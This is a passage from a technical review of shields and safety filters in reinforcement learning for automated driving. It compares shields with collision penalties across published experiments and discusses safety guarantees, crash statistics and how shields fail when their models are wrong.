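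In principle, an intervention penalty also leaves the best driving policy unchanged, because the agent could avoid the penalty by proposing the same action the shield would impose. This argument fails if the shield can use actions that the agent can't. Krasowski and colleagues ran into this mismatch with agents that chose from a short list of actions, because the fallback controller could pick values that weren't on the list.

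During training, the intervention penalty can still give an inexperienced agent a reason to stop driving, just as a large collision penalty can. Suppose the agent earns 1 point per kilometre and the shield overrules it 30 times per kilometre. If it loses 1 point for each intervention, driving has a net score of −29 points per kilometre, while staying parked scores zero.

If the agent records only the **executed action**, its records are accurate, which is why Könighofer and colleagues prefer this option. But the agent then has no records of unsafe actions, so a neural network has to estimate their value from similar situations. If accelerating usually earns a high reward, the network will probably predict a high reward for accelerating where it is unsafe too. Recording **both** actions avoids this problem but gives the learning algorithm some actions that its policy did not choose, which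 not every algorithm can handle.

Researchers have not agreed on what to record for training when a shield replaces the agent's action. Krasowski and colleagues list 20 earlier general-purpose shielding methods. Eight recorded the proposed action, six added a penalty for the intervention and two recorded the executed action. The other four used a special algorithm, shielded the agent only after training or did not fit these categories.

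### Why the learning algorithm matters

An *off-policy* algorithm can learn from any action, whether or not its own policy chose it. The standard example is Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method for training driving agents, is *on-policy*, which means it assumes that its latest records come from its current policy.

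For an on-policy algorithm, a record of the executed action can be badly misleading. Suppose the policy picks accelerations from a bell curve centred on +2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5. The algorithm shifts the centre after each record, by an amount proportional to

(recorded action − centre) / standard deviation²

and to how much better than expected the action turned out. For a typical proposal of 2.5, the first factor is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. For an executed action of −4, it is −6 / 0.25 = −24, so one correction by the shield can pull twelve times as hard as an ordinary step. If braking turned out worse than expected, the pull reverses, and the policy shifts towards accelerating even harder. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy, which softens the effect but does not remove the mismatch.

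Krasowski and colleagues tested this on a pendulum that an agent has to balance upright. They first trained PPO agents with projection and recorded only the executed action. After training, the shield still had to intervene on 76% of steps, and the average reward was −1.14, where 0 is perfect. When they instead recorded the proposed action and penalised interventions, the shield no longer had to intervene and the reward was −0.07. TD3, an off-policy algorithm, reached −0.07 with the executed action alone.

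Recording the proposed action causes a problem for algorithms that update the policy directly, such as PPO. The shield changes the action after the policy has chosen it, so the policy update may need to correct for that change. Krasowski and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Gros and colleagues, which concludes that Q-learning needs no correction in this case, but that methods that update the policy directly do need one when projection is used. It is still unclear whether the correction matters in practice or whether an intervention penalty is enough.

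### When convergence proofs survive

Some learning algorithms are proven to eventually find the best policy. Alshiekh and colleagues show that such a proof can still hold when a shield is added. The proofs apply to a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. If the shield and the road together still form such a process, the algorithm can treat the shield as part of its environment.

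This requires the agent to observe everything that determines the shield's behaviour. Many shields base their decisions on past states as well as the current one. For example, the rule for safe following distances in the previous section allows gentle acceleration for the first half-second after the gap becomes too small, and then requires braking. If the agent observes the speeds and the gap but not how long the gap has been too small, the shield will sometimes allow an action and sometimes not in what looks like the same situation. If the shield's decision depends only on the current state, the agent needs no extra information.

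The shield must also choose replacement actions in the same way throughout training. It may pick them at random, but the probabilities must not change. A shield that updates its risk estimates during training, as Brorholt and colleagues' does, breaks this condition until the estimates settle.

The proof guarantees that the agent will eventually find the best policy the shield allows, but it sets no limit on how long that takes. It also applies only to algorithms that have such a guarantee without a shield, which excludes most training with deep neural networks and most training in which several agents learn at once.

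### The first experiments

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded agents in several small tasks. In one, a robot on a 9-by-9 grid has to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. A shielded agent learned faster than an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions, and it reached the highest reward, which the unshielded agent never did.

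But an unshielded agent with the ordinary penalty also reached the highest reward. The experiment therefore shows that one penalty was too large for one agent, as we would expect from the earlier sections. Alshiekh and colleagues don't say how large that penalty was, and testing two sizes isn't enough to find the best one.

The shielded agent had two other advantages. Its shield came from a precise model of the grid, so it blocked every collision with a wall from the first step. The agent also ranked three actions at a time, and the shield carried out the first safe one. When the shield rejected all three, the agent could learn about four actions from a single step (its three proposals and the shield's choice), while an unshielded agent learned about one. Some of the extra speed probably came from these additional updates rather than from avoiding danger.

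When the task was driving around a block, the shielded agent avoided every crash and learned faster than the unshielded one, even without an intervention penalty. Here too, the agent and the shield had different information. The agent's inputs were the car's position and heading, so it had to learn where the walls were by crashing. The shield's input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. Only one value was used for the crash penalty, and there is no sign that anyone tuned it.

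In the water tank example, the agent opens and closes a valve to save energy. Shielded and unshielded agents all found the best policy, but the shielded ones took much less time. This was true of both Q-learning and SARSA, its on-policy counterpart.

The shield made no difference to performance in *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. It forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any divers, but it didn't help the submarine dodge or destroy enemies. A shield can speed up learning only if it prevents mistakes that hold the agent back, and the surfacing mistakes may not have done so in this game.

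### A larger test of shielding methods

Krasowski and colleagues ran a more thorough comparison of masking, replacement and projection, and published the final version in 2023. Their test tasks were the pendulum and a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and must hover at a fixed point in light, random wind. They trained agents with five algorithms, counting two versions of PPO separately, and repeated each training run with ten random seeds. All three kinds of shield used the same safe set, which the researchers calculated in advance from the equations of motion and the limits on the wind.

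The shielded agents started with higher rewards than the unshielded agents and learned at a similar speed or faster. They never left the safe set, whereas the unshielded agents left it during training, and some still did after their performance had levelled off.

On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave higher average rewards than projection or masking when the agents recorded only their proposed actions. The shield also intervened least often with random replacement, although the comparison with masking is loose. A masked agent cannot propose an unsafe action, so the researchers instead measured how much of the action range the shield left open.

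Adding a constant intervention penalty improved both replacement and projection. Agents trained with the penalty earned the highest rewards, more than the average unshielded agent, and needed the fewest interventions. Krasowski and colleagues left the penalty out of the published rewards, so these agents' scores can be compared with the others.

Projection did especially badly when the agent recorded only its proposed action. One likely reason is that projection gives many different proposals the same result. If the limit is −4 m/s², proposals of −3, 0 and +2 all become −4 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn which was closest to being safe. A random replacement is usually worse than the best safe action, so the agent can usually earn more by proposing that action itself. With projection, a designer can make the intervention penalty proportional to the size of the correction,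 so that a proposal of −3 is penalised less than one of +2.

Recording the executed action, alone or with the proposed one, improved results with projection on the drone task but worsened them with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes actions more, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. This explanation fits the pendulum results less neatly, since PPO did far worse there with projection than with random replacement when only the executed action was recorded. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using an intervention penalty where possible, and recording the executed action only when the algorithm is off-policy.

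The pendulum and drone experiments do not compare a shield with a collision penalty. Both tasks rewarded the agent for how well it balanced or hovered, with no extra penalty when an unshielded agent left the safe set. An unshielded agent with a well-chosen penalty might have done better. The tasks also had no moving obstacles, which are the main difficulty in traffic.

### Do intervention penalties help or hurt?

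An earlier result seems to contradict the advice to add an intervention penalty. In Alshiekh and colleagues' larger grid, of 15 by 9 cells, a robot has to visit two regions while another robot circles the centre. One shielded agent, which ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for unsafe proposals, found the shortest path. The shielded agents with penalties all settled on longer paths.

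Agents that proposed one action at a time took a longer path even without a penalty, so the penalty was not the only cause. The successful agent may have benefited as much from its additional updates as from the lack of a penalty. Alshiekh and colleagues also don't say how many times they repeated each run, so one unlucky run could explain a longer path in the grid. Krasowski and colleagues averaged over 50 runs for each combination of shield and record, so a single run could hardly explain their results for the drone.

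It may also matter how often the best behaviour in each task triggers the shield. The drone gets the most reward when it hovers calmly at its target, where it seldom needs the shield, so the reward and the penalty encourage the same behaviour. The shortest path through the grid probably passes close to the other robot, where the shield intervenes often. An agent that is penalised there early in training may choose a detour and rarely try the shortest path again. That path is still the best one, but the agent has to keep exploring to find that out.

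A car that follows at a comfortable distance drives well and needs few interventions from the shield. But a car merging into dense traffic must get close to other cars, and a penalty for interventions could teach it to wait for a gap that never comes. Krasowski and colleagues warn that the penalty may need careful tuning in other tasks, or may fail altogether if the agent finds a way to avoid interventions without completing the task.

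### Two tests on a simulated road

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zoon, 2021), a master's thesis from Delft, tested shields in CARLA on agents that used a form of deep Q-learning. In the easier task, the car had to stay on a straight, empty road and go as fast as possible. In the harder one, the car could not steer and had to avoid hitting other vehicles in its lane, with an average of about ten vehicles on the road.

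At each step, the agent received a reward equal to its speed as a fraction of the top speed, or −1 if it crashed. The direct penalty for a crash was therefore no larger than the reward for one step at top speed. Zoon adapted this reward from an existing driving environment and suggests that a different reward or longer training might have prevented the remaining collisions, though perhaps with more timid driving. The unshielded agent's results are therefore weak evidence of how well a collision penalty can work.

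Zoon compared it with two shields. The first predicted the next state and checked whether the car could still avoid a crash from there, using a model of the car's response to the pedals and assuming worst-case behaviour from other traffic. The second kept the agent's actions within a range around those of a simple, cautious driver. With both shields, the agent was also trained to stop proposing unsafe actions.

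On the empty road, the unshielded agent crashed often at first but caught up with the shielded ones by the end of its 200 training episodes. All of them then drove at about 22 to 23 metres per second without crashing. The cautious driver that Zoon used to build the second shield reached only 10.2 metres per second, so an agent can become much better than the driver its shield relies on.

In traffic, rewards rose at about the same rate with and without a shield over 1,000 episodes. The unshielded agent drove slightly faster during training, but only it crashed. Zoon then tested the trained agents with the shields switched off. The agents trained without a shield averaged 0.2 collisions per kilometre at 5.5 metres per second, while those trained with either shield had no collisions and averaged 6.0 metres per second. This speed difference is small compared with the variation between the five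 training runs.

Zoon's explanation is that the shield overruled agents more often than the unshielded agent crashed, so the shielded agents had more examples of dangerous driving to learn from. The shield also overruled some actions that would not have led directly to a crash, which may have taught its agents to leave more room. Both effects depend on the agent learning from its overruled actions. To check how much this matters, Zoon compared two ways of learning from them with no such learning at all, using the shield that predicts the next state:

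| How the agent learned from overruled actions | Shield during the test | Collisions per km | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated records of those actions | Off | 0.0 | 6.0 m/s |
| Changed training objective | Off | 0.0 | 7.0 m/s |
| Not at all | Off | 1.1 | 5.2 m/s |
| Not at all | On | 0.0 | 6.5 m/s |

The agent without this learning relied on the shield to brake for it. By the end of training, the shield overruled about a third of its actions. It was also slower during training than the other two, and its results varied much more from run to run. It had trained behind the same shield as the others, so training with a shield was not enough for it to learn to avoid danger.

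The changed training objective looks best in the table, but its true average is less certain because one of its training runs failed from a numerical error and Zoon replaced it with another.

Other driving studies have also found faster learning with shields. Krasowski and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues in which agents with a barrier-function shield learned car-following faster than unshielded agents. In a 2020 study of adaptive cruise control, shielded agents also needed less training data. Brosowsky and colleagues found in 2021 that agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection in the same kind of task. These tasks take place in one lane, where engineers can most easily write an accurate safety model.

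### Raising the penalty when several agents learn

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) raised the collision penalty step by step for two learning algorithms. Two agents had to reach their targets on each of four grid maps without colliding. The algorithms were independent Q-learning, in which each agent ignores the other, and CQ-learning, in which an agent takes the other into account only where they are likely to get in each other's way.

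Larger penalties did not reliably eliminate collisions between the independent agents, and they made the agents take longer to reach their targets. On two of the maps, the agents learned to avoid the penalty by not going to their targets. With CQ-learning, collisions fell quickly at a fairly low penalty, though never quite to zero. The learning algorithm therefore mattered at least as much as the size of the penalty.

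They then compared CQ-learning with and without a shield. Both versions lost 30 points for a collision and 1 point for each move, and gained 100 for reaching the target. The figures below are averages over ten training runs:

| Map | Shortest possible route | Steps without / with shield | Reward without / with shield | Collisions without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 / 7.0 | 89.5 / 93.9 | 0.4 / 0 |
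| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 / 12.1 | 89.0 / 88.4 | 0.2 / 0 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 / 28.4 | 30.4 / 73.9 | 0.9 / 0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 / 12.0 | 84.8 / 88.4 | 0.3 / 0 |

The collision counts appear to be totals over ten test episodes. On the SUNY map, the independent agents had 72.6 collisions but took only about 35 steps per episode, which would be hard to explain if the count covered a single episode. If the counts are totals, the unshielded CQ-learning agents had fewer than one collision in ten episodes on every map.

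The shielded agents did better on three maps and slightly worse on the fourth. The shield helped most on the MIT map, but changing the learning algorithm to independent Q-learning, without a shield, helped more there, with no collisions, 20.8 steps and a reward of 77.3.

The test conditions also favoured the shield. The agents chose a random move 5% of the time, and the shield blocked any that were unsafe. An unshielded agent could only protect itself by keeping away from places where a random move might cause a collision. The shield also received both agents' chosen moves before either moved, whereas no car on a real road has that information about human drivers.

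ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also trained four agents to cross an open space, using a neural-network algorithm. The agents lost 1 point for each collision, and the researchers report no attempt to tune that penalty in this task. The unshielded agents collided 207 times in 20,000 training episodes in one layout and 14,419 times in another. The shielded agents had no collisions in either. Both versions learned about equally well in the first layout, but in the second, the unshielded agents earned higher rewards because they could push through where the shielded ones had to give way. A larger penalty would have narrowed the difference in reward and might have changed how the unshielded agents moved.

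### What a fair comparison would need

All these shields contained a safety model that the unshielded agents didn't get to use. An experimenter could remove this advantage by running the shield's check on the unshielded agent's actions and, whenever an action failed, deducting a point instead of blocking it. Both agents would then get the same warnings, and any remaining difference in learning speed would come from the blocking. None of the experiments above included such an agent. It might do well, because Zoon's shielded agents learned to avoid danger only when they learned from the shield's warnings.

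An experimenter should choose the collision penalty as carefully as the shield. This means trying a range of penalty sizes, preferably with one of the schedules that start small and grow, and comparing the best result with the shielded agent. Comparing the shielded agent with a single fixed penalty gives little information, because that penalty may be the wrong size.

Comparing rewards can also be misleading, because crash penalties make an unshielded agent's learning curve start below a shielded agent's even if the two drive equally well between crashes. Alshiekh and colleagues report that only their unshielded agents had negative rewards, and crash penalties also account for part of the early difference in Zoon's easier task. Reporting crashes and progress along the road separately would show whether the shielded agent had learned to drive better or had only avoided the penalty.

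"Faster" can mean fewer training steps, less computing time or fewer crashes. If a shield doubles the computing time for each step, the shielded agent has to learn in half as many steps to match the penalised agent's total computing time. In a fast simulator, where a crash wastes a fraction of a second, a penalised agent may reach the same standard sooner, even if it has to drive much further. In a real car, 14,419 collisions would rule out the method however quickly the agent learned.

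## What can each method promise on the road?

A shield mathematically guarantees that the car will obey its safety rules as long as the shield's assumptions about the road are true. A collision penalty offers no guarantee, so engineers who rely on one have to drive the trained car a long way, count the crashes and work out how much they can conclude from the count.

### The guarantee and its proof

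The guarantee depends on how strictly the shield checks each action. In the version by Krasowski and colleagues, the check φ(s, a) may equal 1 only if every state that could follow action a

- obeys the safety rules, and
- has at least one verified action of its own.

The proof uses the same induction as for the safe set. If a car has a verified action in its starting state and takes it, the next state obeys the rules and also has a verified action, whatever the traffic does. The same argument applies at each later step until the episode ends.

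A shield's safety proof holds for any policy. A network with random weights gets the same protection as an expert driver, so the guarantee covers training as well as use.

The proof covers only the time until the episode ends. The last state has to obey the rules, but it needs no verified action because the car takes no further steps. In a simulation that stops after 20 seconds, the shield could therefore approve an action that would make the car hit a lorry at 20.1 seconds. Real driving has no such cut-off, so a shield for the road has to check that the car can always reach a state where it can stay safe indefinitely.

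### What has to be true

The safety model must include everything the real car and traffic can do, and it must allow for random variation and whatever the engineers don't know. Krasowski and colleagues say that this kind of guarantee is unavailable without such a model.

The sensors must also be accurate to within a known error. The earlier car, travelling at 20 metres per second behind one travelling at 15, needed a gap of 51.3 metres. If its sensors can mismeasure the gap by 2 metres and the leader's speed by 1 metre per second, the shield has to allow for the worst case of both, and the measured gap must be at least 55.1 metres. A known error therefore only makes the shield more cautious, but this caution does not cover an object that the sensors miss altogether. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the car out of every state marked as a collision, but cannot ensure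 that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

The shield must finish its calculation before the car has to act. Könighofer and colleagues timed their shield for the game Snake. When it looked 17 steps ahead, it always finished within a second. At 20 steps it still averaged less than a second, but the slowest calculation took about three seconds. A car moving at 20 metres per second would travel about 60 metres in that time.

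Finally, the car must always have a safe action available. It has one by definition inside the safe set, but it can end up outside that set, for instance if another driver does something the model ruled out. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield should then brake or allow only the least risky action. Both responses are sensible, but the safety proof no longer applies. If the model contains no safe action to begin with, engineers can't compute a shield and have to lower the safety requirement until they can.

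### "Will not crash" and "will not cause a crash"

Engineers have to weaken a shield's safety guarantee on public roads. An oncoming driver can swerve across the central line at the last moment, and if the shield's model includes this possibility, almost no way of using a two-lane road counts as safe. Krasowski warns that with a badly chosen safety rule, the shield may be able to verify only trivially safe actions, such as standing still at a junction.

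The usual promise for cars is therefore weaker. *Legal safety* means that the car obeys the traffic rules and doesn't cause a crash. An unavoidable crash that someone else causes doesn't count against it. *Passive safety* means that the car will be standing still if a collision happens. Krasowski and colleagues note that safety specifications in practice often take one of these forms, and that researchers have proved legal safety for automated driving. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the source of the safe-distance formula, also defines safety by who is to blame.

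Suppose two cars approach each other, each travelling at 20 metres per second, and one crosses the centre line when they are 40 metres apart. The other brakes at 8 m/s² at once, but they collide after about 1.1 seconds, with the braking car still travelling at 11 metres per second. Its passengers may be badly hurt, yet the braking car satisfies legal safety. It doesn't satisfy passive safety, because it was still moving when they collided.

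A car can also keep the legal promise and still be in many crashes. If its shield brakes hard and often, drivers who follow too closely will hit it from behind, and those drivers will usually be at fault under the rules. Results can change greatly depending on which crashes a study counts. The Gigaflow researchers held their policy responsible for only five of its 187 collisions in recorded American traffic.

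### Small risks over a long trip

Even the weaker promise can be absolute or probabilistic, depending on whether the shield allows any risk.

Könighofer and colleagues compared shields with a crash penalty on a simulated delivery drone flying past buildings in wind that sometimes pushed it off course. Their shields limited the risk over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. With the zero-risk shield, the drone took a long detour round a building and earned a lower final reward. With the other two shields, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly away from the walls. An unshielded drone, with only a penalty for crashing, learned to take the shortest and narrowest route, which had a relatively high risk of collision.

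The earlier example of 100 decisions showed how small risks add up over a trip. In general, if each of n actions independently has a risk ε, the chance of at least one crash is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

A car that acts 25 times a second takes 45,000 steps in a half-hour trip. To keep the whole trip's risk below one in a million by limiting each step separately, the designer would need a limit of about 2 in 100 billion per step. Most steps carry much less risk than the limit allows, so a car with a looser limit may be safe enough in practice, but the shield doesn't guarantee that it is.

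If each trip carries a one-in-a-million risk of a crash, a fleet has a 50% chance of at least one crash after about 693,000 trips. A fleet of 10,000 cars each making four trips a day would reach that number in about 17 days.

### A risk budget for the whole trip

A shield can instead track the risk over the whole trip. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the agent a *violation budget*, the maximum probability with which it may still break the safety rule. Before each step, the agent assigns a budget to each situation that could come next. Some of these budgets may be larger than the current one, but their average, weighted by how likely each situation is, must not exceed it.

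In the earlier example of the lorry and the cyclist, the budget is a 1% crash risk per trip, the car is equally likely to meet either one, and squeezing past has a 2% risk. The agent could assign a 2% risk to meeting the lorry and none to meeting the cyclist, which averages 1%. It may then squeeze past lorries but has to wait behind cyclists. It could also assign 1% to each and squeeze past each half the time.

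This avoids the conflict that Heck and colleagues identified, which arises because a shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other situation. The budget supplies that information in advance. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, within their model, their shield permits every safe policy and no unsafe one.

Some shields estimate probabilities from sampled data and use the worst values consistent with that data. The resulting guarantee has two percentages, such as "with 99% confidence, the risk per trip is at most 1%." The remaining 1% of doubt applies to all trips together, because if the data happened to be misleading, the limit may be wrong for every trip the car makes. In experiments, shields that instead used a single best estimate for each probability could exceed the safety limit.

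### Why a penalty proves nothing about the trained car

Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty ensures safety, but only for optimal policies in a deterministic world. The proof doesn't apply to a trained driving policy, even if the reward is exactly right, because training stops long before anyone can show that the policy is optimal.

Some hazards may also never come up in training. If a hazard occurs once in 10 million kilometres and the agent trains for a million, there is about a 90% chance that the agent never meets it. In that case, no penalty, however large, can teach the agent what to do. Its neural network will still choose an action, based on training situations that it processes in a similar way. Krasowski and colleagues cite evidence from 2018 that reinforcement learning agents struggle in situations unlike their training.

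An agent can earn a good average reward and still act dangerously. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents in a small grid where they could slip into lava. Averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. Some of those falls probably came from exploration, so they don't show how safe the finished policy would be.

Constrained reinforcement learning has the same limitation. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say that methods with a self-adjusting penalty often work well but can't guarantee safety at any particular time. Krasowski says that rewards and cost limits provide safety "in expectation only", meaning on average.

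In principle, engineers could use offline verification to check the finished policy instead, but Krasowski considers this infeasible for many tasks of this kind.

### What crash-free kilometres can show

That leaves statistical evidence. If a car crashes at an average rate of r per kilometre, and its crashes are independent of each other, the chance that it drives N kilometres without one is

e^(−rN)

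For a rate of one crash per million kilometres and a test of 3 million kilometres, the chance of no crashes is e⁻³, or about 5%. A car with that crash rate or higher would pass the test at most one time in 20. If the car does pass, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below one per million kilometres. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the upper limit after N kilometres without a crash is about 3/N. One crash during the test raises the distance needed for the same claim to 4.7 million kilometres, and a second raises it to 6.3 million.

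To show that a car does better than the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, engineers would need about 2.5 million kilometres without such a crash. A hundred test cars that each drive 300 kilometres a day would cover this in under three months. Fatal crashes are much rarer, so the same fleet would have to drive for 27 years without one to support a rate below one per 100 million kilometres.

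Simulated driving is far cheaper. At Gigaflow's price of less than $5 per million kilometres, those 27 years of driving would cost under $1,500 to simulate. But the rule of three would then limit only the crash rate in the simulator and its traffic.

Tests on real roads have a similar problem, because they have to match the conditions in which people will use the car. If only 1% of a 3-million-kilometre test takes place in rain, the car has driven 30,000 kilometres in rain. That result supports only the claim that the car crashes less than once per 10,000 kilometres on rainy roads.

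The software must also stay the same. If the engineers retrain the policy every month and the fleet of a hundred cars drives 900,000 kilometres between updates without a crash, that supports a rate below one crash per 300,000 kilometres. The rule of three doesn't justify adding the months together, even if each new policy is similar to the last, because a small change in a neural network's weights can make it behave differently in a rare situation.

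A shield has the advantage that its proof holds for any policy, so engineers can retrain the agent without invalidating it. They still need statistical evidence for the proof's assumptions, such as that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s². If they record 3,000 emergency stops and none exceeds that limit, the rule of three supports a rate of harder stops below one in 1,000. They can collect this evidence much faster than evidence about crashes, because emergency stops are more common. But a rate below one in 1,000 is weaker than the proof's assumption that harder braking never happens. Unlike the proof, test driving covers the whole car, including its sensors, as well as any danger that the engineers left out of the model.

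### Can engineers remove the shield after training?

An engineer may want to remove the shield because it is too cautious, because the trained network is easier to analyse alone, or because the shield seems unnecessary once the agent has learned to drive safely.

Alshiekh and colleagues argue against removing the shield after training, whether or not the agent is penalized for blocked actions. A penalty does not guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions. Without one, the agent's best policy may well include unsafe actions, because the shield corrects them.

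Zoon's results with simulated cars fit this argument. Without the shield, only the cars that had learned nothing from their overruled actions crashed. But five short training runs on one straight road are not enough to establish that a car that has learned from its overruled actions is safe.

In the Snake experiments, a penalty for blocked actions helped much less. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents in a version of the game that rewarded them for risky attempts to cut off their opponent. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

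| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no intervention penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, intervention penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, intervention penalty | 741 | 925 |

Without the shield, the agent trained without it won most often. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the intervention penalty is harder to learn from than a crash, because the agent receives it for an action that could lead to a later collision rather than at the collision itself. An agent can also lose by collecting apples too slowly, so wins are only a rough measure of safety. With the shield on, no agent lost through a collision, and all four won about equally often.

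### What happened when a drone lost its shield

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, ran a similar test with a simulated drone. Control engineers usually call a shield a *safety filter*. The filter in this test used predictive control to find the nearest safe action, and the intervention penalty was a chosen weight times the squared size of the correction. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, but its permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure. It could therefore earn more reward by breaking the limits, as a car might by speeding.

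The highest possible score was 250. The penalties don't count towards the scores below:

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, best penalty for breaking limits | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, intervention penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

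With a small intervention penalty, the agent came to depend on the filter and could hardly fly without it. With a penalty weight of 10 or more, its average score was the same with or without the filter. However, all the agents, including those with the largest penalties, broke the limits when they flew without the filter, and none did with it on. An engineer therefore can't judge from the average score alone whether it is safe to remove the filter.

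The results also show that adding a shield after training can work nearly as well as training with one, if the designer chooses the penalty carefully and can accept the violations during training. With a shield added afterward, the agent with the best penalty for breaking limits scored only about 2% less than the best shield-trained agent. But it had broken the limits on 67% of its training steps, compared with 0.22% for the shield-trained agent. In tests on a real drone, the best shield-trained agent scored 316.1 out of 375. When the shield was added after training, an agent trained with a penalty for breaking limits scored 311.7, and one trained with neither shield nor penalty scored 263.5.

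### Fading the shield out, or keeping it

If the shield must be removed, it is better to remove it gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) compared sudden and gradual removal in six small grid tasks where the agent couldn't observe everything. The shield was fully active for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. It then either stopped at once or blocked unsafe actions with a probability that fell gradually to zero, so that the agent began to experience the consequences of its mistakes.

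| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

The gradual method removed nearly all the violations, a far better result than in the Snake or drone experiments. Even so, five violations are too many if each one is a crash. The figures are averages over the six tasks for one learning algorithm, and the tasks are much simpler than traffic.

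Recent work mostly treats the shield, or safety filter, as a permanent part of the system. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained and deployed with the same filter can still learn the best policy that obeys the safety rules. However, a filter that blocks more than necessary can rule out good driving. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for competitive games, calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to avoid plans that the filter would interrupt. In *FAITH* (2026), the task reward contains no safety term, so training gives the policy even less incentive to be safe on its own, and the researchers evaluate the policy and filter together.

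The filters in *Turning Safety into Competence* and *FAITH* use neural networks trained on data to judge which actions are safe. The induction proof applies to such a filter only if it never approves an unsafe action. Training a network to judge safety does not prove this, just as training a network to drive does not prove that it will drive safely.

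## How do shields fail?

The formal guarantee holds only while the shield's assumptions are true. Those assumptions can fail in several ways, and the remedies often conflict. For example, a shield that allows for slippery roads and hidden cars is more likely to keep the car from moving at all.

### Brakes that are weaker than the model assumes

Take the earlier car, travelling at 20 metres per second behind one travelling at 15. Its shield assumes that it can always brake at 4 m/s², and therefore requires a gap of 51.3 metres. Now suppose it rains, and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². After the half-second response time it needs 73.5 metres to stop instead of 55.1, so the gap should be

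10.25 + 73.5 − 14.1 = 69.7 metres

The shield still works with the old figure and accepts a gap of 52 metres. If the lead car then brakes at 8 m/s², the agent's car has 55.8 metres left in which to brake after its response time. It hits the lead car at

√(21² − 2 × 3 × 55.8) = 10.3 metres per second

Rain would probably weaken the lead car's braking too. If its maximum deceleration also fell by a quarter, to 6 m/s², the required gap would be 65 metres and the impact speed 8.8 m/s. The shield can't detect the mistake from its own calculation, which is correct for a car that brakes at 4 m/s².

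Engineers could assume a braking rate of 3 m/s² in all weather. The car would then leave a gap of 69.7 metres, or about three and a half seconds of driving, even on dry roads, and other drivers would keep cutting into it. Alternatively, the car could estimate the road's grip and adjust the assumed braking rate as it drives, but the guarantee would depend on that estimate.

A shield generally loses its safety guarantee if its model leaves out a move that real traffic can make. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* proves that a shield that only has to avoid bad states keeps its guarantee even if its model includes moves that real traffic never makes. When the rule also requires the agent to reach a destination, the proof needs a model with exactly the moves that are possible, because an impossible move could add a route to the model that doesn't exist in reality.

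### Robust and adaptive shields

Two papers from 2026 deal with models whose probabilities are unknown. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shield for the worst probabilities that fit the sampled data. They tested the shield on two versions of each of three small tasks (media streaming, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man), with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action and an overall confidence of 95%.

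These robust shields met the required safety level wherever there was enough data to build them. With too little data, the range of possible probabilities was sometimes so wide that no shield could meet that level, so the method produced none. Shields built from a single best estimate of each probability often missed the level at small and moderate sample sizes, even though the agents using them tended to earn high rewards. The researchers measured safety on only 15 test episodes and averaged over three training runs, too few to detect a risk slightly above the allowed level.

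Sampling also can't rule out an outcome that has never occurred. When the possible outcomes aren't known in advance, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that each one has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1% and braking has had the same result every time, their formula requires 368 samples of braking to exclude any other result with 95% confidence. But if black ice makes the car slide on one stop in 1,000, the assumed minimum is wrong, and there is a 69% chance that the car doesn't slide on any of the 368 stops.

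Brorholt and colleagues instead let the shield learn the probabilities while the agent trains. In their gravity-well task, an unshielded agent learned a policy that was unsafe in 99.2% of runs, despite a strong penalty for violations. A shield with the true probabilities reduced this to 4.5%. An adaptive shield, which had to learn them, did about as well at 3.9%, but its agent earned an average reward of only 8.27, compared with 19.86.

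Updating the adaptive shield more often didn't reliably help. With an update every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the share of unsafe runs in the aircraft task rose from 7.0% to 12.9%. In the gravity task, the share fell from 8.2% to zero, but the reward also fell, from 12.92 to −2.32.

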